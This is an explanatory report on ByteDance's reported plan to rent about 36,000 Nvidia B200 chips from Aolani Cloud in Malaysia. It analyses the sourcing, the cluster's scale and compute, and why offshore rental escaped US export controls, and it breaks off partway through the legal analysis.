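# ByteDance's access to Nvidia Blackwell chips through Aolani Cloud in Malaysia

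## What was reported in March 2026

On 12 March 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, planned to use about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia for its work on artificial intelligence. Under the reported plan, another company would buy the chips and rent ByteDance time on them. US rules barred anyone from selling the chips to ByteDance but did not bar another company from renting it time on chips installed outside China.

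The reported arrangement involves four companies. Besides its social media apps, ByteDance develops AI products, including the chatbot Dola and the video-generation model Seedance. *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*, The Decoder's account of the Journal's article, mentions both products. The American company Nvidia designs the chips that most developers use for large AI models. Aolani Cloud, which would own the chips in Malaysia, is a neocloud, a cloud company whose main business is renting out AI chips. In a September announcement, Aolani (2026) said it was founded in 2023 and has its headquarters in Singapore. Aivres, a server maker in California, would supply the machines. Asia Times identifies Aivres as the US subsidiary of Inspur Group, a Chinese technology company.

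### Chips, export controls and rental

The B200 is a graphics processing unit (GPU), a processor that does a very large number of simple calculations at once. Developers link thousands of GPUs to train an AI model, and need more afterwards to run the model for users. The B200 belongs to Blackwell, a generation of Nvidia AI chips that also includes the later B300, or Blackwell Ultra.

Export controls are US rules on which goods and technology may go to which countries, companies and uses, and on when the sender needs a licence from the US government. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. Since 2022 they have restricted Nvidia's sales of its most advanced chips to China, according to The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA*. The Trump administration has loosened them to let licensed Chinese customers buy the H200,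 an older and weaker chip, but Blackwell chips remain restricted.

BIS also keeps the Entity List, a list of organisations that nobody may supply with controlled US goods without a licence. The government is likely to refuse such licences, according to Fidelity's *US adds dozens of Chinese entities to export blacklist, including Inspur units*. Inspur Group has been on the list since 2023. Aivres is not on it, and neither is ByteDance, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*. ByteDance was restricted by the general limits on advanced chips for Chinese companies.

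Offshore rental means paying the owner of a data centre outside China for computing time on its chips. The customer's engineers use the chips over a network, and the hardware does not move or change owner. On 19 November 2026, a new BIS rule began requiring licences for large rentals of this kind, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's analysis, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

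### The Journal's claims and who stands behind them

The Journal based the core of its story on unnamed people familiar with the matter. It also cited company registry documents on Aolani and had statements from Aolani and Nvidia. Reuters, Tom's Hardware and The Decoder each retold the story, and their accounts together show how much support each claim had.

| Claim | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
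| About 500 Blackwell computing systems in Malaysia, with roughly 36,000 B200 chips in all | Unnamed people familiar with the matter |
| Hardware likely to cost more than $2.5 billion | The Journal's unnamed sources |
| Servers to come from Aivres | Unnamed people familiar with the matter |
| Aolani to own and operate the cluster | The Journal; an Aolani statement that its customers do not own the chips fits the claim |
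| ByteDance to use the chips for AI research and development outside China, and to meet growing demand from its customers worldwide | The Journal, with nobody on the record |
| Initial payments already made | The Journal, with no named source in Tom's Hardware's account |
| Aolani has leased servers with older Nvidia H100 chips to ByteDance in Malaysia since February 2025 | The Journal, with no named source in The Decoder's account |
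| Aolani currently operates about $100 million of hardware | An Aolani spokesperson, on the record |

The two quantities in the first row are consistent, because Nvidia's NVL72 rack joins 72 Blackwell chips into one machine, and 500 such racks hold exactly 36,000 chips. Tom's Hardware wrote of 500 NVL72 racks, but Reuters' retelling says only "computing systems", so the racks are an inference, though a good one. Rafay Systems' July 2026 announcement, *Aolani and Rafay Collaborate on One of the Industry's First NVIDIA DSX* (2026), gives the inference some support because it describes management software running on NVL72 racks at Aolani. It does not mention ByteDance, Malaysia or a number of racks.

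The $2.5 billion is an estimate for a purchase that Aolani had yet to complete. In one version of the Reuters story, the hardware would cost that much "if the plan goes through". A fuller version, by Tanna and Christy, omits the condition and gives the figure as the likely cost. The condition matters because the plan would have expanded Aolani's hardware, which the company put at $100 million, about 25-fold, and Tom's Hardware remarked that it was not clear who was paying for the expansion. If the Journal was right that the first payments had gone through, the project was past the talking stage by March but still some way short of 500 working systems.

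Aolani told the Journal that its customers neither own the chips nor have claims over them. The statement is about Aolani's customers in general, and the company has an interest in making it, because a customer with a claim on the hardware would look much more like a buyer. But it agrees with the Journal's description of the deal. Aolani also told Reuters that it follows all the export control regulations that apply to it and aims to serve multiple companies across Asia and globally.

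Nvidia's spokesperson defended the export rules, saying they allow clouds of this kind, and said the company reviews every cloud partner before it can receive Nvidia products. Tom's Hardware took this as confirmation that Nvidia had no objection to ByteDance using the cluster, but the remarks it quotes are about clouds and cloud partners in general. In the statements these outlets quote, neither Nvidia nor Aolani names ByteDance as the customer or says how many chips are involved. ByteDance had not responded to Reuters by publication.

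Reuters could not verify the Journal's account. In one version of its story, none of the three companies had yet replied. Tanna and Christy's version includes Aolani's statement and still notes that Reuters could not immediately verify the report. The version that also includes Nvidia's statement omits that sentence, but Nvidia's statement does not confirm the deal, so the omission should not count as verification.

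Aolani's later announcements do not show whether it carried out the plan. In September 2026 the company announced another 22,000 GPUs for early 2027, in Malaysia and the Philippines, and said these would bring its total deployment to over 48,000. That leaves a little over 26,000 for everything else, nearly 10,000 fewer than the Journal's figure for ByteDance alone. Aolani may have placed a smaller order, or it may have counted only part of the order in its total. It published no breakdown by customer or by chip.

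### Errors in later coverage

Some of the coverage that followed got the deal wrong, and the most misleading slip is the word "buy". It is in the headline of Engadget's *ByteDance will reportedly buy NVIDIA's latest AI chips* and again in that of Semafor's *ByteDance sidesteps US restrictions to buy Nvidia chips* (2026), although Semafor's own text has ByteDance hiring computing power. A purchase is exactly what the US rules ruled out. (A real purchase was under discussion at about the same time, for a different chip. Reuters had reported in February, from one person familiar with the matter, that the US government was willing to let ByteDance buy H200s, and that Nvidia had not agreed to the proposed conditions on their use.)

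w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026) has ByteDance and Aolani deploying "some 500" Blackwell GPUs, and in the next sentence has those GPUs comprising 36,000 chips. The 500 are systems, each with many GPUs inside. The price is a quick check: $2.5 billion spread over 500 GPUs would be $5 million apiece, while over 36,000 it comes to roughly $69,000, with each chip's share of the surrounding server included. The same headline also turns a plan into a finished deployment.

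One copy of the Reuters story, titled *ByteDance Got Around Block on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026), has the wrong chip model in its subheading, where ByteDance "has been able to acquire" 36,000 B300 chips. The body text gives the model as B200, as do the other versions of the story. The error is easy to repeat because the B300 is a Blackwell Ultra chip, and so are the 22,000 chips in Aolani's September announcement, which are part of a separate, later deployment.

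Semafor also calls Aolani a Malaysia-based company. The machines are in Malaysia, but Aolani is headquartered in Singapore, and Xinhua's *Singapore firm plans for up to 500MW AI data center capacity* (2026) describes it as a Singapore firm expanding into Malaysian sites.

Tom's Hardware wrote beneath its headline that BIS was "also on board", but the article quotes nobody from BIS. It argues that the existing rules allowed the arrangement and that regulators had apparently let the earlier H100 lease go ahead. Neither would amount to BIS approving this deal.

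### From Nvidia to ByteDance

The Journal had traced a similar route before, which Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* summarises. Nvidia sold chips to Aivres, a company in Jakarta ended up operating the servers, and INF Tech, a Shanghai startup working on AI for finance and health, gained the use of about 2,300 Blackwell GPUs. Lawyers considered that arrangement legal too. According to Asia Times, *The New York Times* found in September 2026 that servers Aivres had exported to Southeast Asia ultimately served ByteDance and other Chinese customers. A second newspaper therefore supports the link between Aivres and ByteDance, but its finding concerns the trade as a whole, not these 500 systems.

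As the Journal described the Malaysian plan, the hardware changes hands twice and then stays put:

1. Nvidia designs the B200 chips and sells them to Aivres.
2. Aivres builds the chips into servers and sells the servers to Aolani Cloud.
3. Aolani Cloud owns the servers and runs them in Malaysia.
4. ByteDance pays Aolani Cloud for computing time and uses the chips over a network.

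## How large the cluster is: chips, power, cost and computing output

The Journal's figures of 500 systems and 36,000 B200 chips work out to 72 chips per system, so the machines are most likely Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 racks. Five hundred of the common eight-chip servers would hold only 4,000 chips. The newer GB300 NVL72 also holds 72 chips, but they are B300s. GB200 is the name of a module that combines two Blackwell chips with one ordinary processor, and the server maker Supermicro lists the Blackwell chips in its version of the rack as B200s. Both of the Journal's figures are round, so somebody may have calculated one from the other, but using 72 chips per system would still mean they were counting racks.

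### Inside an NVL72 rack

A rack contains 18 compute trays, each with four Blackwell GPUs and two Grace CPUs, the general-purpose processors that supply the GPUs with work. Another nine trays hold switches for NVLink, Nvidia's connection between chips. According to Nvidia's documentation, each switch tray has two switches with 72 ports each, so each of the 18 switches has one port for every one of the rack's 72 GPUs. Data traveling between any two GPUs therefore passes through only one switch.

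Each chip can send 900 gigabytes per second over these links inside the rack, according to *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72*, a specification sheet from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. That is 18 times as fast as the chip's network card, which carries traffic to other racks at 400 gigabits, or 50 gigabytes, per second.

The difference matters because a large model does not fit on one chip. Training software splits it across many chips, which exchange intermediate results throughout every training step. The traffic is especially heavy in mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many small sub-networks called experts and send each token (a word or part of a word) to only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 685 billion parameters, has 256 experts and uses eight per token. If the experts are on different chips, each token's data has to be sent to those chips and the results sent back.

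This exchange can take 30–50% of each training step on eight-chip systems, where the experts are spread across several servers, according to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a paper on Nvidia's training software. On NVL72 racks, Nvidia's engineers placed DeepSeek-V3's experts on 64 chips, four to a chip, which kept the exchange on the fast links. When a model needs more chips than those links connect, they recommend dividing it by layers, because neighbouring layers exchange less data.

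Training one model across all 500 racks would depend on the network between racks, which is slower than the connections within each rack. Tom's Hardware gives the number of racks but does not describe that network, so its report does not show whether ByteDance could use all 36,000 chips efficiently on one model.

### Power and price

Nvidia says each rack consumes about 120 kilowatts, so 500 racks would consume about 60 megawatts (MW). Supermicro's range of 125 to 135 kilowatts per rack gives 62.5 to 67.5 MW. SemiAnalysis's estimate of 1.87 kilowatts per chip, which includes the chip's share of the processors, networking and cooling, gives a similar total of 67 MW for 36,000 chips. The racks would fit within the roughly 80 MW that Xinhua says Aolani had committed in Malaysia in 2026.

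The whole site would need more power, mostly for cooling. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI computing, estimates peak demand at most operators' sites by multiplying the power of the computing equipment by 1.4. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) explains the method, which gives about 84 to 95 MW here.

At a total of $2.5 billion, each rack would cost $5 million, or about $69,000 per chip. That covers more than the chip, since a rack also contains processors, switches, power supplies and cooling equipment. Reuters used the broader phrase "hardware build-out", which could also include storage, the network between racks and installation.

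Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) estimates a capital cost of $17.9 billion for a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, with 473 MW of computing equipment, or about $38 million per MW. At that rate, a cluster of 60 to 67 MW would cost $2.3 billion to $2.5 billion. The Journal's figure is therefore of the right order of magnitude, and high enough that it may include more than the racks alone. This is only a rough check because the Johor site has a different mix of chips, and it doesn't establish what Aolani would get for the money.

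ByteDance would rent the chips rather than buy them, on terms that are not public. SemiAnalysis estimates that an NVL72 chip costs a very large owner $1.86 an hour and rents for $4.00 an hour at retail. For 36,000 chips running all year, that is about $590 million at the owner's cost and $1.26 billion at the retail price. ByteDance would presumably get a discount from retail for renting so many chips, but Aolani is too small to get its own costs down to $1.86. At the full retail price, two years' rent would roughly equal the reported cost of the hardware.

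### Ninety days of training

Researchers measure the size of a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. Nvidia advertises 720 quadrillion operations per second for the rack at 8-bit precision, a compact number format that speeds up training. That is 10 quadrillion per chip, but it assumes that the chip can skip half of the numbers because they are zero, which ordinary training does not allow. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026), a paper on faster training methods, halves the corresponding 16-bit figure for the same reason. The usable 8-bit peak is therefore 5 quadrillion (5 × 10¹⁵) operations per second per chip.

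No training run reaches the peak, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. Nvidia's engineers measured 1,048 trillion operations per second per chip when they trained DeepSeek-V3 on 256 GB200 chips at 8-bit precision, which is 21% of the peak. If the whole cluster worked at that rate for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, the total would be:

36,000 × (5 × 10¹⁵) × 0.21 × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 2.9 × 10²⁶ operations

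This is probably generous for a run of 36,000 chips. The engineers used only 256, and they forced the model to distribute its tokens evenly among the experts, which a model in real training does not do by itself. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an actual training run on B300 chips that reached 21% of their 16-bit peak in steady operation, and 18% including the slow periods after restarts. That peak is less than half the one Nvidia used, so the 21% represents a lower speed than Nvidia's similar percentage. The 18% amounts to about 405 trillion operations per second per chip. At that rate, the Malaysian cluster would complete 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days.

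A training run of 1.1 to 2.9 × 10²⁶ operations would have put ByteDance among the leaders in early 2025. Grok-3, which the American company xAI released that February, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10²⁶ operations. Its successor, Grok 4, had the largest training run known to Epoch AI, at about 5 × 10²⁶. Matching that run would take the whole cluster about five months at the rate of Nvidia's test and 13 months at Beam's.

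Developers have not published the total training compute of the leading models of 2026, so it has to be estimated. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Extending that trend from Grok 4, released in July 2025, gives roughly 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations by July 2026. At the rate of Nvidia's test, the cluster would need more than two years to complete that many. Even at 100% of its peak, it could complete only 1.4 × 10²⁷ in 90 days. The extrapolation is crude, but a 90-day run on this cluster could match the largest training runs of 2026 only if the estimate is far too high.

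A smaller training run can still produce a competitive model. OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5 and outperformed it on many tasks, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). OpenAI put more of its effort into post-training, which is further training on reasoning and other tasks after a model has learned from a large body of text. Epoch AI estimated from limited data that the new reasoning techniques could cut the compute needed for the initial training on text about tenfold at the same performance.

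Developers also need chips for experiments, which may suit a cluster this size better. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, and that training a model like GPT-4.5 cost somewhat under $500 million. By those estimates, the final training run of a flagship model takes up a small part of the research budget, and most of the rest goes to experiments. The Journal's account of the Malaysian plan mentions research and development, but doesn't mention a giant training run.

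### Compared with the largest data centres

Data centres use different chips, so Epoch AI converts their computing power into H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia's older H100 chips that would give the same peak performance. Its figures for the Johor site imply that each H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second. A B200 therefore counts as 2.5 H100s, and the reported cluster is equivalent to about 91,000 H100s.

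| Data centre | H100 equivalents | Power of computing equipment | Computing power relative to the reported cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis (SpaceXAI) | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW | 16 times |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 1,019,000 | 824 MW | 11 times |
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 818,000 | 1,037 MW | 9 times |
| DayOne Nusajaya, Johor (chip owner unknown) | 584,000 | 473 MW | 6 times |
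| Reported Aolani cluster | about 91,000 | 60–67 MW | – |

The American figures are Epoch AI's for late November 2026, and the Johor figures date from October. They are estimates from satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch AI says its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, and an error of that size would not change the order of magnitude. The table exaggerates the gap in one respect, because several customers or many separate jobs can share a data centre, whereas the Journal described the Malaysian chips as capacity for ByteDance.

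In August 2024, the largest AI data centre in Epoch AI's records was a Google site with 80,000 H100 equivalents, similar in size to the planned cluster. The record then doubled about every seven months and had reached 490,000 by the time the Journal published its story, more than five times the size of the planned cluster. Closer matches in the same dataset are an Oracle site on the Indonesian island of Batam, with 84,000, and Alibaba's Zhangbei site in China, with 130,000.

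ByteDance's existing operations are also much larger than the Malaysian cluster. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) estimates that the company occupies about a fifth of China's 24,000 MW of data centre capacity, or nearly 5,000 MW. The Malaysian racks would add little more than 1% to that. But the Chinese total covers data centres of all kinds, and ByteDance could not legally buy Blackwell chips for them.

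### Running finished models

A training run uses thousands of chips together, and a failure can force the run to restart. In inference, which means running a finished model to answer users' requests, each rack can serve its own users. The rack's fast internal links also help with inference, because a model can spread its experts over dozens of chips without using the slower outside network.

An NVL72 rack has 13.4 terabytes of GPU memory. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 would take up about a twentieth of it, leaving most of the memory for conversations in progress. Much larger models would also fit.

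How many users the cluster could serve depends on the model and on what they ask of it, but the training test gives a rough ceiling. Each chip processed 4,020 tokens per second while training DeepSeek-V3. Training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as running the model, so a chip that only had to read text might manage 12,000. For 36,000 chips, that is around 37 trillion tokens a day. ByteDance's Chinese chatbot Doubao has 345 million monthly users, according to Everlyn and colleagues, and the total would come to more than 100,000 tokens a day for every one of them. (Doubao is only a yardstick here: the Journal's account had ByteDance using the chips outside China and for customers worldwide.)

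Writing answers is slower than reading questions. To produce the next token in each conversation, the chips must reread the model and the stored conversations from memory. Nvidia lists the rack's memory speed as 576 terabytes per second, so reading a full memory once takes about 23 milliseconds. Each conversation would then gain at most 43 tokens per second, unless the software used shortcuts such as guessing several tokens at once. Video generation, as in ByteDance's Seedance, takes far more computing per request than a text answer, so the token estimate does not apply to it.

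The two uses also share the same hardware, so if ByteDance set aside half of the racks for its customers, only the other half would be free for training.

### If the cluster is half the reported size

Aolani's September announcement left room for only about 26,000 chips besides its new order, so a smaller cluster is a real possibility. With 18,000 chips in 250 racks, the power draw would fall to 30–34 MW and the computing power to about 45,000 H100 equivalents. The cluster would still be useful for experiments and could serve a very large number of chatbot users, but, like the full-size cluster, it would be far too small to match the largest training runs of 2026.

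The comparison with early 2025 is less certain. At the rate in Nvidia's test, the smaller cluster would complete 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, which is above the level that Grok-3 was the first to pass. At Beam's rate, it would complete about 0.6 × 10²⁶ in that time and need more than five months to reach that level. Matching Grok 4 would take ten months even at the faster rate.

The reported price is some evidence against a cluster that small. If $2.5 billion bought only 250 racks, each would cost $10 million, about twice the price implied by Epoch AI's estimate for the Johor site. If the cluster is half the reported size, the Journal's sources probably overstated both the cost and the number of chips, or Aolani scaled back the plan after they spoke to the paper.

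## Why renting the chips was lawful when buying them was not

US export controls apply when a controlled item goes to another country or passes to a new user there. Selling B200 chips to ByteDance in Malaysia would have done both, but under the reading of the law that BIS had followed since 2009, selling it computing time on another company's chips did neither. This was the case from March to mid-November 2026, although the chips could go to Malaysia without a licence only because BIS had chosen not to enforce a rule that was still formally in effect.

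### The performance threshold

BIS sorts controlled goods into numbered categories. Advanced AI chips belong to category 3A090, and the most powerful of them to its upper tier, 3A090.a. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP). Under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the rule that simplified the category, the formula amounts to:

TPP = operations per second (in trillions) × bit length of each operation

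The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works with. (The official formula counts multiply-and-add steps and doubles them, because each step is two operations. Chip makers' published speeds already count both.) The calculation uses the chip's theoretical peak, without the speed-up from skipping zeros. A B200 can perform 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second on that basis, so its TPP is:

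5,000 × 8 = 40,000

The B200's TPP of 40,000 is more than eight times the upper-tier threshold of 4,800. The choice of number format doesn't change this figure. A B200 performs about twice as many operations per second at 4 bits as at 8, and half as many at 16, so the product of speed and bit length is 40,000 in each case. The older H100, which Aolani reportedly already leased to ByteDance, has a TPP of about 15,800, also far above the threshold.

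BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (June 2026) confirmed that the restrictions on Chinese buyers extend to computers and other products containing controlled chips. ByteDance therefore could not lawfully buy either loose B200s or a finished NVL72 rack.

### From destinations to headquarters

The first controls on these chips date from 7 October 2022. According to BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), they created categories for advanced chips and for computers containing them, and separately restricted supercomputers. BIS later extended the controls on China to Macau. The supercomputer restrictions depended on the machine's location, so they did not apply to a cluster of any size in Malaysia.

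The 2022 version of the chip category was easy to design around. It covered chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more only if they could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia made two models for China, the A800 and H800, with slower links than the originals but most of their computing speed. BIS dropped the link-speed condition in October 2023.

The other gap in the 2022 controls matters more for the Malaysian plan. The controls restricted shipments to China, but a Chinese company could still order the same chips for a data centre elsewhere. BIS closed this gap with a headquarters test, which took effect on 17 November 2023. Under the test, an exporter needs a licence to supply advanced chips to any company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country (one under a US arms embargo, such as China). The requirement applies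 even if the company receiving the chips is outside those countries and Macau, as BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) makes clear.

A ByteDance subsidiary in Malaysia would fail this test even if it had its own building, staff and bank account there. The holding company's registration in the Cayman Islands would not help either, because ByteDance has its headquarters in Beijing. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes in *BIS Clarifies that License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that BIS has never settled whether a company can have more than one ultimate parent. That could matter to a joint venture with owners in several countries, but hardly to a subsidiary that ByteDance owns outright.

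ByteDance's suppliers could apply for a licence, but the requirement amounted to a ban in practice. BIS reviewed applications for Chinese companies' overseas operations under a presumption of denial, meaning it would refuse them unless the applicant gave a strong reason not to.

### Whether a delivery to Malaysia needed a licence

Singapore, where Aolani has its headquarters, and Malaysia were not among the destinations for which the 2023 rule required a licence. A Singaporean company without a Chinese parent could therefore order B200-class chips for a Malaysian site at that time, much as a Japanese or German company could.

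In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which changed this on paper. The rule was intended to regulate the global spread of large chip clusters and the most advanced AI models. It introduced a worldwide licence requirement for upper-tier chips, with easier terms for close US allies. For most other countries, including Malaysia, it capped ordinary licensed imports at 790 million TPP through 2027, though companies with special approval could exceed the cap. The reported cluster would have a combined TPP of 36,000 × 40,000, or 1.44 billion. If the rule had been enforced, Aolani's order alone would have been almost twice the cap for the whole country, and the company would have needed BIS's special approval.

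That never happened. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Days before the deadline, the Trump administration's BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. BIS did not formally rescind it until November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. For those 18 months the regulations still required a licence for Malaysia, and exporters relied on BIS's promise not to enforce that requirement.

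In 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, concluded that BIS had not completed the notifications to Congress and to the office's head that its non-enforcement policy required. Baker McKenzie's lawyers did not think this changed anything for companies that were following the older rules. During the period of the Aolani plan, then, the written regulations required a licence for a delivery to Malaysia, but BIS was not enforcing that requirement.

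The announcement of May 2025 also left the headquarters test in doubt. For the upper tier of chips, the Diffusion Rule had moved the test into the new worldwide requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing that requirement, some exporters asked whether the headquarters test had lapsed with it. If it had, a ByteDance subsidiary in Malaysia could have bought B200s directly and would not have needed Aolani. On 31 May 2026, more than two months after the Journal's story, BIS answered that the test predated the Diffusion Rule and still applied everywhere outside the United States.

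### Why computing time was not an export

BIS takes its permanent authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers exports, reexports, transfers within a foreign country and certain activities of US persons. An export is the shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States in any manner, and a reexport is the shipment or transmission of an item from one foreign country to another. When a ByteDance engineer logs in to a cluster in Malaysia, data and instructions travel to the chips and results travel back, but the chips stay in the building.

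The third term, in-country transfer, is harder to rule out. The act defines it as a change in the end use or end user of an item within the same foreign country, and ByteDance would be the company using the chips. But BIS's regulations describe an end user as a person abroad who both receives and ultimately uses the item, and a cloud customer receives only the chips' output.

BIS addressed rented computing long before it controlled AI chips. In an advisory opinion dated 13 January, BIS (2009) answered a company's questions about grid and cloud computing, in which a provider lets customers run programs on its machines over the internet. It said that providing computing capacity is a service and is not subject to the export regulations, because the provider does not ship or transmit any goods, software or technology to the user. The provider therefore did not have to ask about a customer's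 nationality, and it was not the exporter of any data the customer produced on its machines and sent abroad.

The opinion covers only computing capacity. Sending the customer controlled software to install is an export, as is sending non-public manuals or technical instructions for using the system, if the regulations cover them. Aolani could rent ByteDance time on a B200, but it could not assume that it could also lawfully provide all the related software and engineering help.

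Two later opinions extended the reasoning. In 2011 BIS decided that a cloud provider did not need export licences for foreign IT staff merely because customers kept controlled data on its network. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) covered customers who run a program on the provider's server without downloading it. BIS found that this was not an export of software, because the user sends data to the server and gets processed data back. The finding applied even to foreign government users of some encryption software that would otherwise have required a licence.

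These opinions are a narrow legal basis for a market worth billions of dollars. The law firm Latham & Watkins stresses in *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) that they depend on the facts of each request, concern providers more than users, and were never meant as a complete set of rules for the cloud. But BIS could have abandoned them when it tightened the chip controls in October 2023. It wrote then that it was concerned about Chinese companies' use of rented computing power and asked for public comments, but it left rental unrestricted. The law firm Wiley states without qualification in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that before November 2026, the controls did not bar data centres from giving remote access to users in places where the hardware itself would need a licence. The House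 of Representatives evidently saw a gap too, because in January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to add remote access to the activities that BIS may control.

Renting out computing time did not count as delivering goods, even when the customer was on the Entity List. ByteDance was not on the list, which made the Malaysian plan less awkward for the other companies, but the rental's legality did not depend on that.

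### The H200 policy and its conditions

On 15 January 2026, two months before the Journal's report, the US government published a policy that opened a legal route for selling some advanced chips directly to China (BIS 2026). Until then, BIS had refused licences for such sales by default. It would now consider each application on its merits if the chip had a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

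| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Eligible for case-by-case review |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| B200 | 40,000 | 8,000 | No |
| Limit | below 21,000 | below 6,500 | – |

The B200 fails on both measures. The H200 needed only a modest allowance on the second because it has the same computing speed as the H100 but more and faster memory.

BIS kept the presumption of denial for sales to Chinese companies' operations outside China and the other restricted countries. It would individually review an application to supply H200s to ByteDance in Beijing, but would start from a presumption of denial if the same chips were going to a ByteDance subsidiary in Malaysia.

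Under these conditions, a supplier had to show that sales to China would not delay orders from American customers, and its shipments to China could not exceed half of its US volume for the product. An independent laboratory had to test every shipment before it left the United States. The buyer had to screen its customers to keep prohibited parties from using the chips remotely. BIS also required a list of remote users located in, or with headquarters or an ultimate parent in, China or any of seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

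The last two conditions regulate remote access, even though BIS had decided years earlier that remote access was not an export. BIS could impose them because the hardware needed a licence, and a licence can restrict who uses the hardware. BIS said in its 2009 opinion that if a computer had gone abroad under a licence or licence exception that restricted remote users, the restriction could still apply after the owner began using the computer in a cloud service. It made an exception for clouds in which nobody could tell which machine a given customer was using. Suppliers did not need a licence to send B200s to Malaysia, so BIS had no opportunity to refuse the shipments or to restrict which customers, including ByteDance, could use the chips.

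### Weapons, military intelligence and what the provider knows

In the 2009 opinion, BIS warned that US persons still must not perform any service, including cloud computing, that they know will directly assist work on missiles in certain countries, or on chemical or biological weapons anywhere. This restriction applies to the person's conduct, so it holds even though the service itself is outside the export regulations.

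On 13 May 2025, as it abandoned the Diffusion Rule, BIS applied the same idea in a policy statement on chips used to train AI models. It warned that a licence might be required when someone knew that a model trained for a company headquartered in China would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning covered suppliers who send chips to a cloud provider for such training, owners who switch chips they already have to it, and US persons who help with it. Accompanying guidance listed warning signs of illegal diversion and checks that American companies should make on their customers.

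This part of the law depends on knowledge. BIS defines knowledge to include certainty or near certainty, and also awareness of a high probability that a fact is true or will become true. A company cannot protect itself by deliberately avoiding the facts, because the regulations allow the government to infer awareness from that avoidance.

For Aolani, this meant that knowing its customer was Chinese did not by itself trigger a licence requirement. It would have needed a licence only if it knew, or had strong signs, that ByteDance was training a model for one of the prohibited purposes. The purposes reported by the Journal do not suggest this. A general-purpose model could later help an intelligence agency, but that possibility is well short of a high probability. Cloud providers also often cannot see what their customers run. The company that obtained the 2009 opinion had told BIS the same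 about its own industry.

The weapons restrictions were therefore easy to satisfy in an ordinary commercial deal, and hard for BIS to police. The May 2025 guidance contained a more practical threat. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*, BIS warned that it could put foreign companies on the Entity List for training models of this kind for Chinese parties, even if no export violation had occurred. BIS would not have to show that computing time is an export, and a listing could end the business of a neocloud that depends on Nvidia's hardware.

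### The deal link by link

Each step of the reported plan has a different legal status, and the status of two steps depends on facts the companies have not made public.

| Link | Did an export take place? | Was a licence necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia sells chips to Aivres | No, if Aivres took delivery in the United States | No, on the same condition |
| Aivres sells servers to Aolani in Malaysia | Yes | On paper, but BIS did not enforce the requirement for buyers without a Chinese parent |
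| Aolani rents computing time to ByteDance | No, on BIS's reading since 2009 | No, unless Aolani knew of a prohibited use |

Nvidia and Aivres, which bought the chips from it, are both in California, and a sale within the United States is not an export. The place of delivery still matters because Aivres belongs to Inspur Group, according to Asia Times, and so has an ultimate parent headquartered in China. BIS's guidance applies the headquarters test to every destination outside the United States, so the test did not apply if Nvidia delivered the chips in California. If Nvidia sent them directly to an Aivres factory in Asia, the test's wording would seem to require a licence, even though the buyer was an American company and the machines were going on to Malaysia.

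US export controls also cover certain foreign-made goods that contain enough American content or are the direct product of American technology. BIS has a version of the direct-product rule specifically for advanced chips, so a shipment from a factory in Taiwan to a data centre in Malaysia could need a licence on the same grounds as one from California.

**Aivres to Aolani.** This transfer is the clearest export in the chain, and the point where BIS could most easily have stopped the plan. The Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement was dormant, so only the headquarters test remained. Aolani passes that test if its ultimate parent is outside China, regardless of its own address in Singapore.

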